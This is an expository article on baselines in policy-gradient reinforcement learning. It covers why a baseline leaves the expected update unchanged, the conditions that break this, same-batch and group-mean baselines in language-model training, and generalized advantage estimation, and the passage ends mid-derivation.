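# When a baseline changes the expected update in policy-gradient training

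## Why subtracting a baseline normally leaves the expected update unchanged (1992–2004)

Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The system chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on its adjustable parameters. After each choice it receives a reward, and the algorithm shifts the parameters so that actions with high rewards become more probable. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) set out the basic algorithm for small neural networks with random outputs. Developers now use algorithms derived from it to train large language models, where the action is a piece of text and the reward is a grade for that text.

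In practice, these algorithms subtract a reference value, the *baseline*, from the reward before using it. A response with a reward of 0.7 then counts as good if the baseline is 0.5 and as bad if it is 0.9. Under conditions that are easy to state but also easy to break, the average parameter change is still the same for every baseline. This property, which can be proved in four lines, is called the *invariance* of the expected update.

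### The update rule and its terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given *state*. The state is the information those probabilities depend on. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Han and Hu (2026) spell out this correspondence in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, where every token gets a reward of zero except the last, which gets the grade for the whole response. One can also treat the whole response as a single action and the prompt as the state. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, so when the only reward comes at the end, the return at every token equals that reward.

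Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(a)$ for the reward. In a single state the average reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(a)$. To raise it, one needs its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter:

$$\nabla J = \sum_a r(a)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

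The second step uses the rule that the gradient of a function's logarithm is the function's gradient divided by the function. The right-hand side is an average over actions sampled from the policy, so one can estimate it by sampling actions and averaging the results, without listing every possible action. The factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the *score* of the action, and it points in the direction that makes the action more probable. It also includes division by the action's probability, which corrects for the policy sampling some actions more often than others.

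The update for one sampled action, with a learning rate $\alpha$ and a baseline $b$, is then

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

This is Williams's rule in modern notation. He called the algorithm REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". "Characteristic eligibility" is his name for the score. A single update depends on which action was sampled. The *expected update* is the average of $\Delta\theta$ over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

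People use the term *advantage* in two senses. Strictly, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same state. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $V$, the *value function*, is the expected return from state $s$ before the action is known. In practice nobody knows $Q$ and $V$ exactly, and "advantage" usually means the observed reward or return minus whatever baseline the programmer chose.

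### The proof

Start from the fact that the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to one, whatever the parameters are:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 1.$$

The right-hand side is a constant, so its gradient is zero. Making one action more probable has to make others less probable by the same total amount:

$$\sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0.$$

Rewrite each gradient as the probability times the score. The sum becomes the average score under the policy, and that average is zero:

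$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = 0.$$

A baseline $b(s)$ that depends on the state alone is the same number for every action in that state, so it comes out of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s) \cdot 0 = 0.$$

Subtracting the baseline therefore subtracts zero from the expected update.

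Williams put this argument in an appendix and used it to prove a slightly stronger theorem. If all parameters share one learning rate, the expected update equals that rate times the gradient of the average reward. If the learning rates differ, the expected update may point in a different direction from the gradient, but never in one that lowers the average reward. Each parameter can have its own baseline, because the proof treats each parameter separately. Williams also extended the theorem to episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end, as when a language model's whole response gets one grade. In that case, the algorithm multiplies $r - b$ by the sum of the scores of all the steps.

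Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) gave a more general form of the result, for tasks with rewards along the way, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Their policy gradient theorem expresses the gradient as a sum over states, with $Q(s,a)$ in place of the reward. They pointed out that one can add an arbitrary function of the state to $Q$ because the gradients of the action probabilities sum to zero in every state. They wrote that the choice of function affects none of their theorems but can substantially affect the variance of the estimates.

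Han and Hu give a compact way to see the same thing. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since the average score is zero, the second part vanishes, and the gradient is a covariance:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(r,\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big).$$

A covariance does not change when someone adds a constant to one of its two quantities. Giving every response ten extra points, or subtracting a baseline from every response, leaves it alone. For a constant baseline and *any* way of choosing actions, including ways that break the proof above, a line of algebra gives

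$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(r,\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[r] - b\big)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big].$$

The baseline appears only in the last term, where it multiplies the average score. That term is exactly how much the baseline changes the expected update, so the baseline has no effect when the average score is zero.

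### An example with two actions

Suppose a policy has one state, two actions A and B, and one parameter, a logit $z$. It picks A with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and B with probability $1 - p$. This is the simplest case of a unit that Williams analyzed. Its score is $1 - p$ when the policy picks A and $-p$ when it picks B. If $p = 0.8$, the scores are 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, and their average is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) = 0$, as the proof requires. Suppose also that A earns a reward of 1, B earns a reward of 0, and the learning rate is 1.

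| Baseline $b$ | Update after A | Update after B | Expected update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The individual updates differ greatly between baselines. With a baseline of 0, only A moves the parameter. With 0.5, B's reward is below the baseline, so both outcomes push toward A. With −1, B gets positive credit even though its reward is 0, and each time it comes up the policy moves toward it by 0.8, twice as far as A moves it the other way. But B comes up only one time in five, so it contributes $0.2 \times (-0.8) = -0.16$ to the expected update. A contributes $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, and the sum is 0.16 again. Calculating the gradient directly gives the same value, since the average reward is $p$ and its slope with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p) = 0.16$.

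### What the baseline does change

The last column of the table shows the reason for using a baseline. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, treated the baseline as a *control variate*, a standard device from numerical simulation. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, one subtracts a second noisy quantity whose average is already known, and the noise partly cancels. Here the second quantity is the baseline times the score, which has an average of zero, so one can choose the baseline solely to reduce noise.

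They also worked out which constant baseline gives the least noise. For immediate rewards it is

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\, r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\big]},$$

an average of the rewards in which actions with large scores count for more. In the two-action example this comes to 0.032/0.16 = 0.2. The update is then 0.16 after A and 0.16 after B, so there is no noise left. For any other baseline the standard deviation is $0.4\,\lvert b - 0.2 \rvert$.

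The usual baseline in practice is an estimate of the average reward, which here is 0.8. It gives the update a standard deviation of 0.24, three times as large as with no baseline. Using no baseline does well in this example because the rewards are close to zero. If the rewards were 100 for A and 99 for B, the expected update would still be 0.16, but the update's standard deviation would be about 40 without a baseline and still 0.24 with the average reward as the baseline. The average reward is therefore a safe choice more than an optimal one. Brunskill (2026) presents it as near-optimal in *Lecture 6* of Stanford's reinforcement learning course, and Greensmith and colleagues agree that it is good when the size of the score is only weakly related to the reward. Han and Hu doubt that this condition holds for language models, since longer responses have larger scores and length tends to correlate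 with reward.

A baseline can also change where a training run ends up by changing the noise in the updates, even when it leaves the expected update unchanged. Williams noted that with two actions, positive rewards and a baseline of zero, a run can settle on the worse action.

### The four conditions

The proof and the step from a gradient estimate to a parameter change together rest on four conditions.

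1. **The action comes from the policy whose score the update uses, or the update fully reweights it to that policy.** Call the policy under training the *learner* and the policy that generated the data the *sampler* (Lehmann's terms are target policy and behavior policy). Training is *on-policy* when they are the same and *off-policy* when they differ. Suppose that in the example a sampler picks A and B with probability 0.5 each, while the learner still has 0.8 and 0.2. The average score is now −0.3, and the expected update is $0.1 + 0.3b$. It is 0.1 for a baseline of 0 and 0.25 for a baseline of 0.5, and for a baseline of −1 it is −0.2, so that training makes the better action less probable. The remedy is to multiply each sample by its *importance ratio*, the learner's probability of the action divided by the sampler's. The ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. They turn the scores into 0.32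 and −0.32, the average is zero again, and the expected update returns to 0.16 for every baseline. The ratios have to go in as they are, with no cap or other adjustment, and the sampler has to give some probability to every action that the learner might take.

2. **The baseline is independent of the sampled action, given the state.** It may vary with the state, and it may be random. Williams allowed a running average of past rewards, for instance, provided that its computation never used the current action or the current reward. With several independent responses to one prompt, the average reward of the *other* responses, the leave-one-out baseline, qualifies as well. What cannot be allowed in general is information about the action itself. In the extreme case the baseline is the very reward that the action has just earned. Then $r - b$ is always zero, and so is the expected update. Strictly,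 Williams's proof needs a little less than independence: the baseline's average must be the same whichever action came up.

3. **The weight on the score does not itself depend on the baseline.** In the update rule above, the baseline enters once, in $r - b$, and everything else that multiplies the score is fixed without it. Suppose that a programmer decides to learn only from successes and drops every sample for which $r - b$ is negative. With a baseline of 0 the expected update in the example is still 0.16. With 0.5, the rule discards every B, and what remains is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. The baseline now decides which samples count. PPO, a widely used successor of REINFORCE, has a rule in which the sign of $r - b$ plays such a part.

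4. **The parameter change is linear in the gradient estimate.** The proof is about the average of the gradient estimate. To carry it over to the parameters, the average change has to be the change that the average estimate would produce, and this holds when the algorithm multiplies the estimate by a fixed learning rate. Suppose instead that the algorithm looks only at the sign of each estimate and takes a step of size 1 in that direction. In the example the expected step is 0.8 for a baseline of 0, 1 for a baseline of 0.5 and 0.6 for a baseline of −1. The average gradient estimate is 0.16 in all three cases.

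Williams included all of these conditions in his definition of the algorithm. He required the baseline to be conditionally independent of the output and the learning rate to depend only on the parameters and the time step, and he assumed that the network learns from its own actions. These conditions are sufficient to leave the expected update unchanged, but they are not strictly necessary, because the effects of a violation can happen to cancel. How much a particular violation changes the expected update has to be worked out case by case.

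### Why the distribution of states is not a condition

The conditions restrict where the actions come from but not where the states come from, even though a different sampler usually changes both. For example, a language model that continues somebody else's half-finished sentence starts from a state it might never have reached by itself.

The proof, however, applies to each state separately. In each state the probabilities sum to one, so the average score is zero and the baseline contributes nothing. The total is therefore zero however the states are weighted. If the example had a second state in which the policy picked its two actions with equal probability, the scores there would be 0.5 and −0.5, which also average to zero. The baseline would contribute nothing whether training visited this state half the time or once in a thousand steps. Brunskill's lecture slides apply the same argument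 to tasks with many steps. They split the average at the moment of the action, holding fixed everything up to the current state and averaging over the action alone. The result is zero for every possible past, so the probabilities of those pasts don't affect it.

The distribution of states does affect whether the expected update is the gradient of the average reward. In the theorem of Sutton and colleagues, the sum over states weights each one by how often the current policy visits it. The formula has no term for how these frequencies change with the parameters, so the gradient can be estimated from the states visited while running the policy. If the states come from a different policy, the weights are wrong and the expected update is generally no longer that gradient, but it can still be the same for every baseline.

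Han and Hu describe a case common in language-model training. Multiplying the importance ratios of all the tokens in a response gives a ratio for the whole response, and weighting by this ratio makes the expected update equal to the true gradient. But over a long response, small differences multiply into ratios that span several orders of magnitude, and a few samples dominate the update. Many algorithms therefore weight each token only by its own ratio. This corrects for the choice of each token but not for the preceding text, which still comes from the sampler. The resulting update follows the gradient of a substitute objective, which approximates the real one when the two policies are close. As long as the ratios are unmodified, any baseline that is independent of the response given the prompt also leaves this update unchanged on average.

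## Baselines computed from the same samples they are subtracted from (from 2010)

Williams allowed a running average of past rewards as a baseline, but excluded the current reward from it. Many implementations instead collect a batch of actions and rewards, fit a baseline to the batch, and subtract the fitted values from those same rewards. Each reward then affects the baseline that is subtracted from it, even though the fitted function $b(s)$ takes only the state as input. If the policy had sampled a better action, the reward would have been higher, and so would the fitted baseline. Because the baseline depends on the sampled action, the proof that it leaves the expected update unchanged no longer applies.

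Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that computing a baseline from the same samples it is subtracted from biases the gradient estimate, so its average no longer equals the true gradient. They credit the point to Tang and Abbeel (2010), whose *On a Connection between Importance Sampling and the Likelihood Ratio Policy Gradient* derives the policy gradient from importance sampling.

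### The weight of a sample's own reward

In a simple setting one can work out exactly how large the effect is. Suppose a batch holds $N$ independent decisions. In decision $i$ the policy sees a state $s_i$, samples an action $a_i$ and earns a reward $r_i$ that depends on nothing else in the batch. Suppose also that the baseline is a weighted sum of the rewards,

$$b_i = \sum_j H_{ij}\, r_j,$$

where the weights $H_{ij}$ depend only on the states. Averaging the rewards within each state has this form, and so does ordinary linear regression on features of the state. Write $h_i = H_{ii}$ for the weight of a sample's own reward in its own baseline, which statisticians call its leverage.

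Sample $i$ contributes $(r_i - b_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ to the gradient estimate. Taking the sample's own reward out of the sum gives

$$(r_i - b_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) = (1 - h_i)\, r_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}\, r_j\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Now hold all the states fixed and average over the actions and rewards. In the second term, every $r_j$ belongs to a different decision and is independent of $a_i$. The average of each product is therefore the product of the averages, and the average score is zero. Only the first term remains:

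$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i - b_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\big] = (1 - h_i)\, \nabla J(s_i),$$

where $\nabla J(s_i)$ is the gradient of the average reward in state $s_i$. The contribution keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor $1 - h_i$.

The group-mean baseline is the average reward of $G$ responses to one prompt, including the response being scored. Each response has weight $1/G$ in that average, so its contribution to the expected update is multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. The two-action example, in which A has probability 0.8 and earns 1 while B earns 0, confirms this for $G = 2$. If both samples are the same action, both advantages are zero. With probability 0.32 there is one of each, and the baseline is 0.5. A then contributes $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ and B contributes $-0.5 \times (-0.8) = 0.4$, an average of 0.25. The expected update is therefore $0.32 \times 0.25 = 0.08$, half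 of the correct 0.16.

The leave-one-out baseline excludes the response's own reward, so $h = 0$ and the expected update does not shrink. In the example, the advantages in a mixed pair are 1 and −1 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, and the expected update is 0.16.

At the other extreme, the baseline is flexible enough to reproduce every return in the batch. Then $h = 1$ for every sample, so every advantage is zero and training stops. *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Kota, Mishra and colleagues, 2017) describes this case for a batch with one episode per starting state.

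The average advantage does not show whether a baseline changes the expected update. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) call a batch centered when its advantages sum to zero, and they distinguish this property from unbiasedness. The group mean, the leave-one-out baseline and the perfect fit all give centered batches, but the group mean scales the expected update by $(G-1)/G$, the leave-one-out baseline leaves it unchanged, and the perfect fit reduces it to zero. A constant chosen in advance rarely centers a batch, yet it does not change the expected update.

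### Uneven weights and rare states

A factor that is the same for every sample does little harm, because a larger learning rate makes up for it. It does more harm when $h$ differs between samples. Suppose a batch contains ten samples of a common state and one of a rare state, and the baseline is the average reward in each state. In the common state $h = 0.1$, so the expected update is 90% of its full size. In the rare state, the baseline equals the only reward, so the advantage is zero whatever the policy did. If every batch looks like this, the policy never learns anything about the rare state.

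When the states share one parameter, the uneven factors can reverse the expected update. Suppose a single logit controls the choice between A and B in both states, and both actions have probability 0.5. In the common state A is better by 0.08, which gives a gradient of $0.25 \times 0.08 = 0.02$ per sample. In the rare state B is better by 1, which gives $-0.25$. For a batch with ten samples from the common state and one from the rare state, the expected update with a baseline fixed in advance is $10 \times 0.02 - 0.25 = -0.05$, toward B. With the same-batch average, the rare state's term is zero and the expected update is $10 \times 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.18$, toward A.

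Linear regression usually does less damage than this on average. The leverages in a regression add up to the number of fitted coefficients (in the example, $10 \times 0.1 + 1 = 2$, one coefficient per state). A regression with 20 coefficients on 50,000 independent samples therefore removes 0.04% of the average sample's contribution. But the loss falls mostly on samples whose states differ from the rest of the batch, and the policy may have the most to learn from those samples.

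### Updating the policy before refitting the baseline

Most policy-gradient programs with a learned value function avoid the problem by refitting that function last. They collect a batch, compute advantages with the value function from the previous iteration, update the policy, and then refit the value function to the new returns. The old value function cannot depend on the new rewards, whereas refitting first would add bias. Kota and colleagues credit this warning to the work that introduced generalized advantage estimation, a widely used way to compute advantages from a value function.

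With this order, the baseline is somewhat outdated. If the policy has changed a lot since the last iteration, the old values predict the new returns poorly. As long as the value function is used only as a baseline, poor predictions make the update noisier but don't change its average.

For neural networks, the factor $1 - h$ is only a guide, because the weight of each reward in the fit then depends on the rewards themselves. Tucker and colleagues say that the size of the bias depends on whatever limits the fit, such as the size of the network or stopping its training early, and is hard to analyze. They found the wrong order in published research code for a method called Stein control variates.

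In tasks with several steps, an early action affects later rewards and states in the same episode. If the fit includes the returns from those later steps, the baseline depends on the early action even when the fit leaves out that action's own return. To be safe, the fit has to leave out the whole episode.

Kota and colleagues divide the episodes into $K$ parts and fit a separate baseline for each part, using only the episodes in the other parts. Each baseline is then up to date and still independent of the actions it is used to evaluate. They tested the method on three simulated walking robots with five random seeds each, and scored each run by its average return over the whole of training. With 50,000 samples and TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each step can move the policy, four parts scored higher than no division on all three robots (1,093 against 911, 848 against 728, and 1,676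 against 1,595). But the standard deviations of these scores ranged from 243 to 681. With a second algorithm, the score rose on one robot and fell on the other two, from 895 to 776 and from 1,636 to 1,628. With 5,000 samples, the results were mixed for both algorithms. Kota and colleagues conclude that no single $K$ is best. Each baseline is fitted to only part of the batch, and the scores are too noisy to show whether the added independence is worth the lost data.

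### Group means in language-model training

Same-batch baselines became standard in training language models because they remove the need for a separate value function. The best-known algorithm of this kind, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which has separate effects. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the leave-one-out baseline.

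Han and Hu point out that the choice between the two baselines hardly matters. For every response in every group,

$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,\big(r_i - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the group mean. The two advantages differ by a constant factor in each individual sample, which is a stronger statement than equality on average. Their noise differs by the same factor as their mean, so neither has a better ratio of signal to noise. The learning rate absorbs the factor, and Han and Hu therefore call Dr. GRPO practically equivalent to RLOO.

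This holds as long as all groups have the same size. If one prompt gets 2 responses and another gets 16, subtracting the group mean scales the first prompt's expected update by 1/2 and the second's by 15/16, and no single learning rate corrects both. The leave-one-out baseline doesn't change the expected update for either prompt.

### Discarded groups

When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero under either baseline. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this happens often on very hard and very easy prompts. If $p$ is the probability of a right answer, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

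$$q = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The calculation above already includes the uniform groups, which contribute zero to the update, so keeping them in the batch doesn't change the result. But they use computation, so a programmer may prefer to discard them and draw replacements.

If the program redraws the group for the same prompt until the rewards differ, every group that enters the update is mixed. Groups with equal rewards contributed zero to the original expected update, so it was $q$ times the average over mixed groups. The new expected update is that average, which is the original divided by $q$. For $G = 8$, the factor $1/q$ is about 1.01 at $p = 0.5$, 1.8 at $p = 0.1$ and 12.9 at both $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.99$. Redrawing therefore gives prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves much more weight relative to those in the middle.

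The outcome is different if the replacement comes from a new prompt drawn at random. A prompt with $p = 0.01$ still has 12.9 times its usual effect when one of its groups survives, but only 7.7% of its groups do, so the two factors cancel. The whole update grows by a factor of one over the average of $q$ across prompts, and the prompts keep their relative weights. The source of the replacements therefore determines whether discarding groups changes what the policy learns or only how fast it learns.

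### Two meanings of "biased"

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, seem to contradict Han and Hu. They study the same group-mean advantage, again without dividing by the standard deviation, and find that it is systematically too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones.

Yang and colleagues compare $r_i - \bar r$ with $r_i - p$, the advantage computed from the true success rate $p$, and average the difference over mixed groups only. A mixed group of eight has at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 0.125 even if the true success rate is 0.01. A right answer then gets an advantage of at most 0.875 instead of 0.99. For success rates spread evenly below 0.25 and groups of up to eight, they show that the advantage in a mixed group is too low with a probability above 78%, and for success rates below 0.125 it is always too low.

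The two-action example shows how this is consistent with an unbiased update. Here A is a right answer, so the prompt is easy ($p = 0.8$), and the policy samples two responses.

| Rewards in the group | Probability | Mean error of the advantages | Update, group mean | Update, leave-one-out | Update, true average 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.64 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.32 | +0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
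| 0 and 0 | 0.04 | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Average over all groups | | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the mixed groups the advantages are 0.3 too high on average, as Yang and colleagues say. Over all groups the errors cancel, and they say they are not claiming that the group mean is biased when every group is counted. The last two columns show the update. With the true average as the baseline, part of the update comes from the uniform groups. With the leave-one-out baseline, the uniform groups contribute nothing, and the mixed groups contribute enough more to make up the difference.

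Yang and colleagues measure the error of an advantage within a selected part of the groups, while Han and Hu measure the average of the gradient estimate over all groups. Both results are correct. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the policy learns too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones, but this does not follow from their result, because hard and easy prompts both keep $(G-1)/G$ of their expected update. If the program redraws uniform groups for the same prompt, very hard prompts get several times more than their share.

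Yang and colleagues also propose a remedy that uses a running estimate of the model's accuracy to give harder prompts more weight. They report that adding it to GRPO and its variants improves results on five mathematical reasoning benchmarks. This is some evidence that extra weight on hard prompts helps training. But the extra weight would change the objective, and a programmer could want it with any baseline.

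### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

The derivation of the factor $1 - h$ also assumed that the reward of one response does not depend on the other responses. Developers deliberately break this assumption in some newer training methods. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so they counter this by rewarding a response for differing from the others in its group. Each response then affects the rewards of the others, so even the leave-one-out baseline is no longer independent of it.

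Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out the consequences. Their objective $J$ is the average reward of a group of $G$ responses, and the reward may be any function that treats the other members of the group alike. For a response $y$, let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward it can expect for itself, and let $\text{ext}(y)$ be the total reward that the other $G - 1$ responses can expect when $y$ is in their group. They call the second quantity the externality. Changing the policy changes both, so the true gradient is

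$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

An ordinary policy-gradient update multiplies the score of each response by that response's reward alone. With a baseline from outside the group, its average contains $\text{own}(y)$ and lacks $\text{ext}(y)$. The leave-one-out baseline then subtracts the average reward of the others, and this brings the externality in with the wrong sign:

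$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\text{own}(y) - \tfrac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The group mean gives the same direction, again scaled down by a factor of $(G-1)/G$. For ordinary rewards, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every $y$, so it drops out and the classical result holds. Otherwise the policy learns to prefer responses that lower the rewards of others in the group, which is why Gao and colleagues speak of a tournament. They argue that the group baseline also fails a developer who doesn't care about the group's total reward and wants to credit each response only for what it earns itself. That aim requires zero weight on the externality, but the group baseline's weight is negative for every group size.

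The effect is strongest with two responses per prompt. Suppose both are good answers with a quality of 0.8, and the reward triples the quality when they differ. Two different answers earn 2.4 each and two identical ones earn 0.8 each, but in both cases each reward equals the group mean and the advantages are zero. More generally, a bonus that depends symmetrically on pairs of responses enters the true gradient twice, once through the response's own reward and once through the rewards of the others. With a group baseline its weight is $1 - 1/(G-1)$. The share that survives is therefore

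$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)},$$

which is 0 for $G = 2$, 1/3 for $G = 4$ and 3/7 for $G = 8$. It never reaches one half.

To restore the true gradient, Gao and colleagues give every response the group's total reward and subtract a baseline that they compute as if the response had never existed. If $R$ is the total reward of a set of responses and $\mathcal{G}$ the whole group, the advantage of $y$ is

$$R(\mathcal{G}) - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal{G} \setminus \{y\}).$$

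The second term does not involve $y$, so it is a valid baseline. The method, called Team-GRPO, needs no extra calls to a reward model for bonuses that compare pairs of responses. With $G = 2$, the one remaining response has no other to be compared with, so Team-GRPO estimates the baseline from that response and the rest of the batch. For groups of four or more, the estimate has 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance it has with leave-one-out, but a larger batch reduces variance and does not reduce bias.

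For two kinds of reward, the theory also predicts where training ends. The first gives each answer a fixed quality plus a bonus of size $\lambda$ for differing from the other sampled answers. Gao and colleagues tested this case on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. The model answered four-option prompts with a single letter, so they could read its probabilities directly. The four options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the predicted probability of the best option is 0.54 for the true objective. With a group-mean baseline, it is 1 for $G = 2$, 0.875 for $G = 4$ and 0.79 for $G = 8$. With a baseline from outside the group, it is 0.75. After 500 training steps, the absolute errors of the four probabilities added up to at most 0.018 in each of the 12 runs for which the theory has an exact prediction.

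The second kind of reward is meant to make the model's answers follow a target distribution. Each response earns twice the target share of its answer, minus the fraction of the other responses that gave the same answer. This reward is highest on average exactly when the policy matches the target. Gao and colleagues used it on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. Gao and colleagues then measured the squared distance between its answers and the real ones on 510 questions not seen in training. In the table, the third column applies their formula to an invented question on which people split 60/30/10, and the last column gives the measured errors.

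| Baseline | Group size | Predicted end point for a 60/30/10 split | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.197 |
| Group mean | 2 | 100/0/0 | 0.491 |
| Group mean | 4 | 95/5/0 | 0.181 |
| Group mean | 8 | 85/15/0 | 0.179 |
| From outside the group | 2 | 80/20/0 | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 60/30/10 | 0.081 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 60/30/10 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 60/30/10 | 0.077 |

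With two responses per question, subtracting the group mean led the model to give the majority answer nearly every time, and it ended up much further from human opinion than before training. Larger groups reduced the error, but with eight responses it was still more than twice that of Team-GRPO.

Gao and colleagues computed the end points for six group-dependent reward structures from recent methods. For one of them, which divides a unit of reward among the correct responses, the group mean reaches the optimum at every group size they tried. In some other cases, strengthening the bonus is enough to correct the end point. For a symmetric pairwise bonus and $G = 4$, tripling $\lambda$ makes up for the lost two thirds, and in the four-option test it moved the trained model to the right end point. With $G = 2$, none of the bonus remains after the mean is subtracted, so raising $\lambda$ has no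 effect. No coefficient works when the reward multiplies quality by distance from the other responses, as in the published method DARLING, because the bonus is then larger for the better of two responses and no longer symmetric.

They trained the same model with a reward of this last kind on open-ended prompts, and tested it on NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts the distinct answers among ten samples. The model scored 4.33 before this training. With two responses per prompt, training with the group mean reduced the score to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. The group-mean model's individual answers were better, scoring 9.04 for quality against 8.51 for the Team-GRPO model's. Raising the diversity weight from 0.25 to 2 made the group-mean model's responses more alike, because the larger weight only amplified the differences in quality.

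## Value functions that also enter the estimated return (from 2015)

A poor value function does not change the expected update as long as the algorithm only subtracts it at the current state. Many algorithms also use the value function to estimate the return. They observe the rewards for a few steps, then add the predicted value of the state they have reached in place of the remaining rewards. This is called *bootstrapping*, because one estimate depends on another.

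The prediction for the current state is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on which action the policy picks. The prediction for a later state does depend on the action, which helped determine that state, so an error in it gives some actions more credit than others. Sutton and Barto make this distinction in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*. They call a value function a *critic* only if the algorithm bootstraps from it, since only bootstrapping introduces bias.

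### Generalized advantage estimation

Suppose an algorithm observes $k$ rewards and then bootstraps. Its estimate of the advantage is

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \underbrace{\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j}}_{\text{observed rewards}} + \underbrace{\gamma^k V(s_{t+k})}_{\text{predicted rest}} - \underbrace{V(s_t)}_{\text{baseline}}.$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $V$ is zero once the episode has ended. A small $k$ keeps the noise low because few random rewards enter the estimate, but it also makes the estimate rely heavily on $V$.

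Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, avoided choosing a single $k$. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages the estimates for all $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step:

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\big(\hat A_t^{(1)} + \lambda \hat A_t^{(2)} + \lambda^2 \hat A_t^{(3)} + \dots\big) = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l},$$

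where $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ is the one-step estimate. With $\lambda = 0$, only $\delta_t$ remains.

Collecting the terms shows where $V$ enters. The value of the current state always has the coefficient $-1$. The value of the state $k$ steps later appears in two neighboring terms of the sum, once with $+\gamma^k\lambda^{k-1}$ and once with $-\gamma^k\lambda^k$, so its coefficient is

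$$\gamma^k \lambda^{k-1}(1-\lambda).$$

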